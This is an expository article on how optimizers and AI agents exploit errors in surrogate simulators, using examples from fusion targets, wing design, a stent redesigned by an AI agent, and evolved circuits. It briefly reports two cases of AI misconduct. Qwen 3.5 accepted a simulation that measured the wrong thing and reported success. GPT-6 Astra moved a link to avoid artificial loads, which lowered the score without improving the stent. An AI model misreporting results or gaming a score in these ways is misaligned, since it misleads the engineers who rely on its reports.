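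One success cannot show whether 50% or 74% was the better estimate. The yield is more informative, since the team had projected two to three times the 2021 record and the shot produced 2.3 times as much. Humbird said at the time that one good prediction does not validate a model. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots at 2.05 MJ also agreed with the predictions, so the method is beginning to build a track record like the one weather forecasters have.

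### How far the correction reaches

The forecast assumes that the old defects will recur in the new design and that the simulator correctly predicts how the yield changes between the two designs. Both assumptions were reasonable in 2022, because the laser energy rose by only 8% and the capsule became slightly thicker. In the 2009 step, the energy had risen by a factor of nearly 100.

The method becomes risky for designs further from those already tested, because the inferred defects also compensate for the simulator's own mistakes. In the first campaign, physicists had to adjust the simulated x-rays by up to 60% at some moments to match the motion of the shell. Crandall reports that a better rule for how the plastic responds to pressure then reduced the adjustment to about 20%. Much of the apparent x-ray error had therefore come from how the simulation treated the plastic, so the old adjustment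 would have been wrong for a diamond capsule.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that shots of one capsule design release a quarter of the simulated energy. One analyst blames weak x-rays and another blames mixing. Both predict that a slightly thicker capsule would also release about a quarter of its simulated energy. For a capsule thick enough to stop the mixing, the first analyst still predicts a quarter, but the second predicts the full amount. The old shots fit both explanations equally well, so researchers have to test the capsule that stops the mixing to learn which explanation is right.

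Kustowski and colleagues would also like to use such forecasts to choose designs. They compared three untested designs, with forecast chances of ignition between 74 and 93%, and proposed a semi-automated search that favours designs whose yield varies little. But such a search could pick a laser pulse whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

Other researchers are automating more of the search for designs. *High-dimensional inverse design of inertial fusion implosions via differentiable simulation* (2026) uses a simulator to work backwards from a desired implosion to a design. Language models are newer to the field. *Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction* (2026), a paper on predicting implosions, cites no earlier use of pretrained language models in inertial fusion. The December 2022 shot tested a forecast for a target designed by people,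 and it is unclear whether the facility has yet tested one proposed by an AI agent.

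## Wing design and why the best-scoring design is overrated

If an optimizer scores a thousand designs in a simulator and keeps the best one, the winner's score is usually too high, even when the simulator overestimates as often as it underestimates. A design comes top partly because it is good and partly because the simulator overestimates it, and a larger search finds larger overestimates. Researchers have studied this problem in detail for aircraft wings, where an optimizer can score thousands of candidates in about an hour.

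### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler first reported that the overestimate shrinks quickly, based on a misleading simulation. For options one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raised it from 0.22 to 0.54.

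A design search compares far more than three options. Suppose that each design's score is its true value plus an error, and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero, independently of each other. True values have standard deviation t and errors have standard deviation e, so scores have standard deviation √(t² + e²). Let k(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of n designs then has

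expected score = k(n) × √(t² + e²)

Differences in true value account for a fraction t² / (t² + e²) of the variance in scores. With normal distributions, the same fraction of any particular score is real on average, and the rest is error. Multiplying the winner's score by this fraction gives

expected true value = k(n) × t² / √(t² + e²)

and subtracting one from the other gives

expected overestimate = k(n) × e² / √(t² + e²)

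The table uses t = 1 and e = 0.5, which describes a fairly good simulator.

| Designs searched | k(n) | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

The best-scoring of a thousand designs is still very good, since only about one design in 500 is worth 2.90 or more. A perfect simulator would have found one worth 3.24, so the simulator's errors lowered the value of the chosen design by only 0.34. Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision itself is not a bad one, but a naive estimate of its value is too optimistic. The winner's curse in contract bidding is similar, because the firm with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

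Trusting the winner's score is harmful when the design must meet a safety limit. Suppose a design is safe only if its true value is at least 3. The winner scores 3.62, and an engineer who knows that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 might put the chance of falling short at 11%. The correct figure is about 59%. The engineer's estimate assumes that the simulator is as likely to underrate the design as to overrate it, which is true of a design picked before scoring but not of the winner.

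### Errors that vary between designs

The formula applies when errors are about the same size for every design, but a surrogate's errors usually grow with distance from its training data. Suppose an optimizer searches a thousand designs close to the data, where e is 0.5, and another thousand far from it, where e is 2. The top-scoring nearby design scores about 3.62 and is worth 2.90, while the top-scoring distant design scores about 7.25 and is worth 1.45. The optimizer will almost always return a distant design, which is not only overrated but also worse than the nearby one. Even if the search included only ten distant designs, one of them would have the top score about 40% of the time.

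*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, describes both problems as forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. It calls the disappointment that follows from any imperfect correlation between score and value "regressional." The "extremal" form occurs when the search leaves the range in which the correlation holds, which a weak search may never do.

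Rare large errors do more damage than common small ones. Suppose one design in a hundred triggers a flaw in the simulator that adds 10 to its score, while the other errors stay as in the table. A search of a thousand designs would include about ten that trigger the flaw, and the highest-scoring of these would score about 11.7 but have a true value of about 1.4. An engineer who tested 20 randomly chosen designs would have an 82% chance of missing the flaw.

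*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how the correlation between score and true value depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation fades only slowly as selection gets stricter. If they follow a power law, which makes very large errors much more common, the correlation can turn negative, and stricter selection then picks worse designs. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection stays useful when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become relatively more common.

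The relationship between error and true value also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case where large errors go with low true values, and the true value of the selected options falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. The steel rod has a similar relationship, because the formula overestimates strength more for thinner rods.

### An accurate model with an illusory gain

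A model can be accurate almost everywhere and still be useless for choosing a design. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with one setting, from 0 to 1. The output rises in proportion to the setting until just below 1, then drops to zero. A pump would behave like this if it delivered more the faster it ran, but failed just short of full speed.

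An analyst fits a straight line through zero to unlimited, noise-free data. If the output peaks at a setting of 0.99, the line's error is at most 1.5% of the maximum output at every setting up to that point. The optimizer follows the line to a setting of 1, where the line predicts 99.5% of the maximum but the true output is zero.

More data would not help, because the error comes from fitting a straight line, not from chance. Analysts often guard against overestimates by choosing an option with a model fitted to half the data and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other half, but that does not help here because both halves give the same line. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop may be unlikely with a single variable, but real problems have many variables and therefore many more places for such errors. Engineering also has sudden failures, such as buckling.

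A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem, because analysts have to restrain it to stop it from fitting noise, and this biases its predictions where data are sparse. To see how large the effect can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated placing refugees in cities under conditions where no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method, which uses the same fitted model to choose a policy and evaluate it, estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real placements had reported gains of 22 to 75%.

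The real gains may still have been positive. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the research groups produced new estimates that don't depend on a model, and these supported a gain. Such estimates use the outcomes of people who had already been sent, by chance, to the city the new policy would choose for them. No such outcomes exist for a wing that has never flown, so engineers can get them only by building it.

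The practice is common in research on data-driven decisions. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported such gains. In 53 of them, the researchers relied on a model to evaluate the chosen policy, and in 35 of those 53, it was the same model that had chosen the policy.

### WingBench

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave optimizers and AI agents a wing design task with two simulators, one fast and one slow. Each wing has 38 variables. Twenty set the profile of its cross-section, and 18 set its outline and how it changes along the span. The goal is a high ratio of lift to drag, which lets an aircraft carry its weight with less thrust. The score combines the ratios at three speeds, between 79 and 85% of the speed of sound. The task has three versions, for low, nominal and high lift.

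The fast simulator is a surrogate called AeroTransformer, which scores a wing in about a second. The slow one computes the airflow around the wing and takes about 30 processor-core hours on average. Each run allows up to 4,096 surrogate queries and 32 flow simulations, one after another. The optimizer or agent then recommends a single wing.

Yang and colleagues recorded 6,629 flow simulations, of which 4,009 returned no score. In 2,730 of these, the software could not build an acceptable mesh of the air around the wing. In nearly all the others, the flow calculation ran out of time or stopped with an error.

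AeroTransformer's predictions didn't show this problem, because its developers had trained it only on simulations that finished. It returns a number for any wing, often a high one for wings that the flow simulator can't handle. One optimizer used all its surrogate queries first, then submitted the 32 wings with the highest predicted scores. In ten runs of the low-lift task, it submitted 320 wings this way, and none received a score.

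Yang and colleagues also tried to predict the failures. They trained three standard classifiers on the dataset used to build the surrogate and measured the chance that each would rate a random failing wing as riskier than a random successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on wings from the dataset, but only 0.41 to 0.75 on wings that optimizers had proposed, depending on the task and the classifier. On the low-lift task, the three classifiers scored 0.41, 0.50 and 0.52. Part of the drop may have occurred because the dataset defined failure under different flow conditions. Even so, a classifier that predicts failure moderately well for ordinary designs may do no better than chance on the designs an optimizer selects.

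### How the optimizers and agents did

Three of the five conventional optimizers use CMA-ES, a method that repeatedly samples a group of designs and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. The first doesn't use the flow results. The second uses them to choose which wing to test next from an existing list. The third, the feedback-guided version, also uses them to change which new wings it generates. Yang and colleagues gave the same kind of feedback to a fourth optimizer, differential evolution, which makes new designs by combining existing ones. The fifth, SMAC3, uses flow simulations alone, without the surrogate.

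The table covers the wings recommended after 32 flow simulations. Each cell gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the recommended wing received a score, followed by the average lift-to-drag score of those wings. The last row is for an AI agent that could write its own analysis code and choose its own approach.

| Method | Low lift | Nominal lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, ignores flow results | 0 | 4; 33.2 | 5; 32.1 |
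| CMA-ES, reorders a fixed list | 0 | 4; 33.2 | 5; 32.1 |
| CMA-ES, feedback-guided | 6; 16.8 | 10; 33.0 | 10; 31.6 |
| Differential evolution, feedback-guided | 10; 17.5 | 10; 31.1 | 10; 27.1 |
| SMAC3, no surrogate | 9; 10.6 | 7; 17.0 | 6; 12.8 |
| AI agent | 9; 18.2 | 10; 33.0 | 9; 30.4 |

The two CMA-ES versions that keep to a fixed list have the highest averages at nominal and high lift, but only because the averages leave out failed runs. Reordering the list barely helped, since the wings on it shared the same faults. But when feedback changed the wings that the optimizer proposed, the share of flow simulations that returned a score rose from 26% to 77% at nominal lift and from 37% to 77% at high lift. At low lift it reached only 4%.

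The agent's results were close to those of the best optimizers, but the comparison was unequal. Four of the optimizers started with 62 earlier flow results, while the agent had the surrogate's source dataset, and the comparison did not control for total computation.

All the agents used the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Yang and colleagues also tested agents that had to write a reflection after each result, and others that had to choose among several plans before acting. After four flow simulations, the free agents had produced 29 working recommendations out of 30, the reflecting agents 30 and the planning agents 28. No approach had the best quality on all three tasks.

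Some of the agents' records show the optimizer's curse. In one nominal-lift run, the agent searched the surrogate with CMA-ES and submitted a wing with a predicted score of 32.76, which scored 32.06 in the flow simulator. The next wing had a predicted score of 35.70 but scored 33.15, so the overestimate grew from 0.70 to 2.55. The agent then penalized designs for distance from the source data, and its next two wings both scored 33.40. In a low-lift run, one wing had a higher predicted score than the wing before it (19.08 against 18.30) but a lower score in the flow simulator (15.74 against 16.04).

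### What a failed simulation means

Yang and colleagues caution that a failed simulation doesn't show that a wing is physically impossible. They reran the original meshing program on 1,913 shapes that had failed at the meshing stage, and all but one failed again, but 605 of them produced an acceptable mesh when given more mesh layers. Time limits account for 31% of the failures among the conventional optimizers, so some of those simulations might finish on faster computers. An optimizer that learns to avoid failures is partly learning the limits of the software and may pass over good wings.

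A successful simulation doesn't show that a wing is good, either. The score that WingBench uses as ground truth comes from another simulator, and nobody has built these wings or tested them in a wind tunnel. When Yang and colleagues compared repeated simulations of the same wing, the runs agreed on whether the wing got a score in 800 of 809 cases. That shows the process is consistent, but the simulator could still make the same error every time. If the flow simulator has errors that favour unusual wings, an optimizer with access to it can exploit those too, and the result would count as an improvement on WingBench.

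### Cars, airfoils and circuits

Other benchmarks show the same pattern. In *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), several optimizers minimized a car's drag as predicted by a surrogate. All of them reported very low drag, with cars whose rear ends drooped unrealistically. ShapeBench has no slower simulator for the car task, so only the odd shapes and automated diagnostics revealed the problem. For airfoils, which did have a slower simulator, the surrogate's average error in drag can be as low as 0.37% in smooth conditions. But in a task that maximized lift over drag, the surrogate's score for the best design was off by about 9%, partly because dividing lift by drag magnifies small errors. In another airfoil task, which covered several flight conditions, the error on the best designs never exceeded 2.67%.

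In *EngiBench*, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) found a larger failure in the design of a power converter, a circuit that changes one direct-current voltage into another. They trained one surrogate to predict the circuit's voltage gain and another to predict the ripple in its output. An optimizer then used the surrogates to draw a trade-off curve of designs that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. When they ran these designs through a circuit simulator, the resulting curve differed sharply from the predicted one in all ten runs. They mainly blame the ripple, whose extreme values are hard to learn. The same kind of surrogate had earlier passed experimental tests in turbomachinery design, but that success did not carry over to the power converter.

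### Shrinking scores and penalizing uncertainty

Engineers can check the best-scoring design in an independent model or add noise to the simulation during the search. They can also use several statistical methods to try to correct the scores or restrict the search.

The most direct correction is to multiply each score by t² / (t² + e²), the fraction of it that is real on average. In the example with a thousand designs, this fraction is 0.8, and the winner's score shrinks from 3.62 to its expected true value of 2.90. For distant designs with e = 2, the fraction is 0.2, so the best score shrinks from 7.25 to 1.45 and the nearby design wins again. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian corrections of this kind, which pull each estimate towards a prior (what the analyst expected before seeing the score). Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*,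 tested a version at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods.

The correction depends on accurate values of t and e. An analyst who wrongly uses e = 0.5 for the distant design corrects its score to 5.80, four times what it should be. The Meta paper acknowledges that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing between charities, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. That objection seems to apply to new kinds of machine too. A company can estimate t and e from its records of many similar experiments, but the designer of the first machine of its kind has no such records.

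Another defence is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score, so that the optimizer favours designs the surrogate can predict well. The penalty may have to be larger than people expect. With a penalty of two standard deviations, the nearby design in the example drops to 2.62 and the distant one to 3.25, so the distant design still ranks higher. The penalty has to reach about 2.4 standard deviations before the nearby design overtakes it, and a longer search would require a larger penalty.

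The optimizer also needs an estimate of each prediction's uncertainty, and learned models' error estimates are least reliable outside their training data. A common method is to train several models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In Bastani and colleagues' example, all the models would be the same straight line, so they would make identical predictions for the setting where the output is zero. Disagreement can also make an accurate prediction look doubtful. One WingBench agent put off testing a family of wings partly because its own set of models predicted 22.91 for a candidate, while AeroTransformer predicted 24.85. The wing scored 24.89 when the agent tested it.

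### Staying near the data and testing during the search

An engineer can also restrict the optimizer to designs close to those already simulated, but it may then miss the best ones. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compared surrogates for airfoil design. Strict limits on the shapes prevented the breakdown that occurred in an earlier run, but they also seemed to keep the optimizer from finding better airfoils. A surrogate trained on shapes from a generative model, which makes new shapes that resemble known ones, led to a higher lift-to-drag ratio. All of these results came from a simplified simulation that ignored the air's viscosity.

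Staying close to the data is not a complete safeguard. In the straight-line example, the analyst has unlimited data right up to the setting where the output fails. The model is completely wrong about the optimizer's choice, even though that choice is as close to the data as it could be.

WingBench gives the best evidence for feeding slow simulation results back into the search, since doing so greatly improved reliability at nominal and high lift. But 32 simulations cannot cover a space with 38 variables. The method also corrects the surrogate only towards the slower simulator, so errors that the two share remain. To remove those, engineers would have to feed back experimental results, as the fusion physicists did.

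### An error bound for laser pulses

Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, derive a limit on how far a surrogate can mislead a search. They trained a surrogate on a million examples from LILAC, a program that simulates how a fuel pellet implodes under direct laser light. The surrogate's average error was 1.4%. They then trained generative models to propose laser pulses that, according to the surrogate, would produce a requested result.

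For any proposed pulse, let the predicted miss be the distance between the requested result and the surrogate's prediction, and let the simulated miss be the distance between the requested result and LILAC's. The bound is

| predicted miss − simulated miss | ≤ surrogate's error for that pulse

This bound follows from the triangle inequality and always holds, but it helps only where the surrogate's error is known to be small. An average error of 1.4% over ordinary pulses doesn't guarantee a small error on a pulse that a search has selected. Finding the error for that pulse requires running LILAC on it, which makes the bound unnecessary. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could find pulses for which the surrogate is badly wrong, and so get a good score with a poor design.

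They took several precautions. Training rewarded their generators for staying close to known pulses, and in one test the new pulses were on average no further from the training data than held-out pulses. They also ran the final designs in LILAC. For each of 60 pulses that already performed well, they set a target of 10% more fusion energy with no extra laser energy and kept the candidate with the highest predicted gain. One generator's pulses gained 17.7% on average in LILAC, and 86% of them beat the target. Another generator's pulses gained only 2.8%. The selection rule required a predicted gain of at least 10%, so if those pulses met it, the surrogate overrated their gain by at least 7 percentage points on average.

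LILAC works in one dimension, so it assumes a perfectly round implosion and can't show whether a new pulse would make the implosion lopsided. Lopsidedness was one of the defects that made the early ignition targets lose most of their yield. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also adapted their models to 300 past experiments, and the surrogate's error rose to 8%, nearly as large as the gain they had asked for. They leave tests on new shots to future work.

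## A stent redesigned by an AI agent and checked in a second model

Engineers can check how much of an optimized design's score is real by running the design in an independent model, a second simulator that the optimizer did not use and that makes different approximations. A team at Helmholtz-Zentrum Hereon, a German research centre, did this in November 2026 for a stent that the language model GPT-6 Astra had redesigned. By the team's measure, the new design strained the metal 25% less than the original in the first simulator and 14% less in the second, but nobody has made the redesigned stent.

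### The task and the loop

A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors crimp it onto a balloon, move it to the narrowing and expand it by inflating the balloon. It stays open after they remove the balloon. The magnesium-alloy stent in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* has five rings of zigzag struts. As it opens, the metal bends mostly at the 60 turns of the zigzag, called crowns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but its alloys stretch much less before breaking than the alloys used in permanent stents, so whether the stent is damaged depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

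The team scored each design by averaging that strain over the five most strained mesh elements in each crown, then taking the 90th percentile of the 60 averages. Lower scores are better, and the original design scored 0.160. A new design also had to be as wide inside after expansion as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal, within small tolerances.

The first simulator takes about two hours per design. It computes how the stent expands and springs back, but leaves out the vessel, the crimping and any damage to the metal.

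The agent writes a file that can set about 1,650 values in the stent's computer-aided design model, from the width of the struts to tiny bumps on the edge of a single crown. Other programs build the shape, simulate it and score it. The agent receives the strain in every crown and can analyse the full results with its own code. It then proposes up to three more designs. It had 15 simulations, including one of the original design.

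The agent's thirteenth design scored 0.1085, 32% lower than the original, and the model calls cost $19. Three quarters of the gain came from the first round of three designs. Compared with the original, the best design has more metal at the tips of most crowns, and the straight legs between crowns are a fifth longer. From its third design on, the agent set between 800 and 1,200 values each time, but it mostly gave whole families of crowns the same shape, so 27 to 40 values are enough to describe such a design.

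To test whether the agent was using the simulation results or only prior knowledge, the team restarted the run after its first round, with the strain figures shuffled between crowns. Of the 18 crowns the agent then predicted would be most strained, 14 were among the worst in the shuffled figures and only one in the real ones. An agent that follows simulation results this closely will presumably follow the simulator's errors too.

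Some of the score could also be luck, because each design gets a new mesh. The team rebuilt four good designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, and all four scored worse, by up to 0.003. This is a small case of the optimizer's curse, and the agent's gain of 0.052 is far larger. But rebuilding can't reveal errors common to every run, such as a mistake in the rule for how the metal behaves.

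### Tosca's falling stress target

For comparison, the team ran Tosca, an industrial optimizer that moves the surface points of a mesh in small steps, for 15 simulations. They set it to lower the peak stress on the surfaces it could move while keeping the amount of metal constant. They then judged its designs by the same strain score they used for the agent's designs.

The score fell by 10% by the third simulation, then drifted at a slightly worse level, while Tosca's stress target kept falling, to 39% below its starting value. The strain was concentrated in small patches around the links and supports, which Tosca could not move and its target did not cover. In the worst element, the plastic strain (the permanent part of the deformation) reached 0.47.

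The simulator's rule for the metal comes from one tensile test, which ended at a plastic strain of 0.177 and a stress of 247.5 MPa. Beyond that strain, the simulator holds the stress at 247.5 MPa however far the metal stretches. An element at a strain of 0.47, about 2.7 times the highest in the test, has the same simulated stress as one at 0.177. Both would score the same against a stress target, even if the target covered the patches.

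This is a case of exploiting model error, since nobody had measured how the alloy behaves at such strains. The error probably also made Tosca's target easier to meet, because simulated metal that neither hardens nor cracks can keep deforming, so the surfaces beside it deform less. A better material rule alone would not have solved the problem, because the team had also set a faulty target that left out the patches.

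The table shows how the best valid designs differ from the original. The last two columns leave out the six crowns next to the supports.

| Best valid design | Score | Most strained crown | Most strained element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −32% | −32% | −32% |
| Tosca, from the original | −10% | −3% | +5% |
| Tosca, from the agent's early fix | −20% | −21% | −17% |

Even the best design from Tosca's first run, which came before the drift, made the most strained element worse.

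The third row shows that Tosca did well when it started from a sounder design. In an early session, the language model had proposed struts of uniform width, without the original's narrowed tips. This change lowered the score by 7.5% and kept the strain in every element within the range of the material data. Starting from that design, with the same target and material rule, Tosca lowered the score by another 14% within four simulations and held it there. The flaw in the rule did harm only when the search reached strains that the tensile test had not covered.

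The team used Tosca's standard settings, and they write that an expert might well succeed in optimizing this stent with a different set-up. They also tried two set-ups closer to their own score, but neither produced a design that beat the original in their simulations.

Numerical error also made Tosca's result look better on a simpler part, a plate with a hole that comes with the software as an example. On Tosca's own mesh, with 16 elements around a quarter of the hole, its best design had a peak stress of 95.5 MPa. On a mesh with 96 elements, the same design reached 109.4 MPa, because the hole's outline had a sharp step that the coarse mesh could not resolve. The coarse mesh also understated the peak stress in the language models' designs, by 4 to 10%. Those agents could only add smooth bumps to the outline, and had been told that the team would judge their designs on the finer mesh.

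### Supports, percentages and wrong set-ups

The language models sometimes made similar mistakes. In the simulator, three fixed points stop the stent from sliding or turning, but they also put an artificial load on the crowns nearby. In one early trial, the team gave GPT-6 Astra all the numbers but removed every mention of stents and physics. The model moved a link away from one of those crowns, which avoided the artificial load but didn't improve the stent and made it shorten 66% more.

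A percentage limit on shortening would also favour longer stents, even if they shortened by the same amount. The original stent is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%, when it expands. For a 41 mm stent, the same 1.33 mm would be only 3.2%. Of the three early answers from prompts that described the part as a stent, two made it longer. The team therefore set the limit in millimetres.

The researchers also did not let the agent set up the simulation. In separate trials, six language models had to write a whole simulation for a stretched bar whose best shape is known. Five of the six produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in one session out of nine. In three others, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as a bar with no pulling force on it, and reported success.

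A simulation can run to completion and still be wrong. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulations for 50 simple structural and thermal problems. They counted a run as complete if it produced at least one image of the results. Automatic repair rules raised the completion rate from 69% to 77%, but human raters' quality scores, based on the images, did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Letting the model read the error log and rewrite its script worked better, with 93% of runs complete and an average quality of 3.6 out of 4. A rater who sees only an image may still miss a wrong load or material.

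For the stent, people wrote and checked the loads, supports, material rule and score before the first model call, and the agent could change only the shape. This prevents the kind of mistake Qwen 3.5 made, but not errors people make in the set-up. The set-up they wrote for the stent included both the artificial support loads and the flat stress rule.

### The second simulator

The second simulator models the whole deployment, from crimping to balloon removal. Its model of the metal accounts for loads that reverse direction, different behavior under tension and compression, and the growth of tiny holes that lead to fracture. A run took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 for the agent's. The team checked only one of the agent's designs this way, an earlier one that had scored 25% better than the original, and has not run the design that scored 32% better.

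After the full deployment, the redesigned stent's 90th-percentile crown strain was 14% lower than the original's, and the strain in its most strained crown was 24% lower. Its most damaged spot began to fail when the stent had opened to 16.1 mm, compared with 15.2 mm for the original, and had 63% less damage at full expansion. But the new design spreads the strain more widely, so more of its metal passed the damage threshold (8.6%, up from 7.0%). It also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and some facing crown tips touched when it was fully crimped. The first simulator could not have shown these last two problems because it leaves out crimping.

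The fall from 25 to 14% might seem to measure how much the agent exploited the first simulator, but the two figures describe different things. The first simulator opens the stent from a diameter of 16 mm to about 23 mm. The second crimps it to about 10 mm and then opens it to 23 mm, so the diameter changes by 19 mm in total. Crimping and then undoing the crimp accounts for 12 mm of that. After crimping alone, the agent's design was about 12% less strained than the original. Suppose that strain builds up in proportion to the change in diameter, and that the 12% advantage applies to those 12 mm and the 25% advantage to the other 7 mm. The advantage over the whole deployment would then be

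(12/19) × 12% + (7/19) × 25% ≈ 17%

By this crude estimate, the extra steps could explain most of the fall, even if the first simulator was right about expansion. The remaining 3 points could come from the better material rule, exploited errors, or the different alloys used in the two simulators. Running both designs in the second simulator with the first alloy and no crimping would help separate these causes.

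The result is still good evidence that the agent's gain was more than an artefact of the first simulator. The second simulator was not used to choose the design, so errors it does not share with the first are as likely to count against the design as for it. Errors common to both simulators, however, could make the design look better than it is in both.

### Errors that two simulators share

In the earlier example of a search through a thousand designs, the winner scored 3.62 but was worth only 2.90, an overestimate of 0.72. Suppose an engineer scores the winner again in a second simulator that is just as accurate as the first, and let s be the fraction of the error variance that the two simulators share. On average,

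fall from the first score to the second = (1 − s) × overestimate

If the simulators share no errors, the second score averages 2.90 and shows the whole overestimate. If they share half their errors, it averages 3.26, so a design that needs a true value of at least 3 to be safe would probably pass both simulators and still be unsafe. If they share all their errors, the two scores are identical and the second simulation does not detect any of the overestimate.

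Measurements of s for engineering simulators seem rare, but a classic experiment shows that separately written programs can share many errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence task from the same specification. Each program ran on a million test cases and was right more than 99% of the time. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many.

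About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and didn't blame the specification for the shared faults. They also cautioned that they had tested only one small problem, and that running several versions can still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

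Scientists disagree about whether comparing simulators counts as validation. Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, call this use of comparisons "improper and dangerous". *Reliability in the Face of Complexity; The Challenge of High-End Scientific Computing*, which deals with simulations of plasma in space, recommends comparing independent calculations as one of the best ways to validate a large program. Astronomers have little choice because they cannot experiment on stars. The objection has more force for stents because their makers can run experiments.

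Comparisons find errors when the programs work differently. *The Cosmic Code Comparison Project* (2007) compared ten programs that simulate how matter clumps in the universe. Over wide ranges of mass, they agreed to within 5% on how many clumps of each mass form. But the programs that refine their grid as they run produced far too few small clumps, because they all started from too coarse a grid. A comparison among only those programs could have missed the problem. *Grand challenges in protoplanetary disc modelling* (2016) describes a comparison of programs that simulate gas heated by a star. Those programs agreed perfectly with each other but not with the standard formula that everyone had used to validate them.

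The two simulators must differ in the physics that matters. *Equation of State and Constitutive Models for Numerical Simulations of Dust Impacts* (2013), on dust hitting a spacecraft, notes that accuracy depends as much on the material models as on the numerical method. It recommends comparing models only if they differ significantly, for instance if only one includes melting. The stent check met this standard because the second simulator added crimping, load reversals and damage.

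Simulators may be less likely to have independent errors when AI writes them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in making many versions of a program. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models share more errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between the errors in different models' single answers to estimation questions. Simulation code is a different task, but if the errors of two AI-written simulators correlated at 0.6, the second would reveal only 40% of an overestimate by the first.

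### What only a real stent could show

The stent's two simulators have a good deal in common. Dirk Steglich, who built the second one with Jacques Besson, also works at Hereon. He supplied the original stent design, ran the check and helped produce the tensile data behind the first simulator. *SMART-RIm*, by Steglich, Bohlen and Wiese, describes that dataset, which also covers the alloy used in the second simulator. The tests used round bars 4 or 5 mm thick, loaded along their length, and those with reversed loads changed direction at 5% strain. The stent's struts are less than 1 mm wide, and its crowns bend to about 15% strain. If both material rules rest on tests like these, they may share the same errors for thin, sharply bent struts.

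Manufacturing could cause another shared error. *Computational micromechanics of bioabsorbable magnesium stents* simulated the individual crystals in a strut. The number of crystals across the strut had little effect on the predicted risk of failure, but the way manufacturing aligns them may matter more. A stent laser-cut from a tube may therefore behave differently from the test bars.

Neither simulator models corrosion, although the stent is meant to dissolve. Galvin, Cummins and colleagues (2016), in *Plastic strains during stent deployment have a critical influence*, found in experiments that the strain from deployment strongly affects how fast magnesium stents corrode. The agent's design has lower peak strains but more metal past the damage threshold, so it is unclear whether the new stent would last longer in the body than the original.

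In its final summary of the 32% design, the agent wrote that the results are "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation" and recommended studies with finer meshes and different supports. A first physical test would be fairly simple and would put only the stents at risk. Someone could cut both designs from magnesium tube, crimp them, expand them on a balloon and look for cracks.

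## Flapping wings and an evolved circuit, two designs that were built

Nobody has built the WingBench wings or the agent's stent, but since the 1990s a few research groups have built and measured designs that their optimizers produced. In 2019 one group built and tested small flapping wings and found that its simulator's ranking of them was closer to the reverse of the correct order than to the correct order. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had a search program test every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The circuit it found worked, but it depended on physical details that no circuit diagram includes.

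### Sixteen flapping wings

Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, searched for wings that give a lot of lift for little power and torque. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best designs of each round and varies them to make new ones. No single wing is best on all three measures, so the algorithm returned more than 100 wings with different trade-offs.

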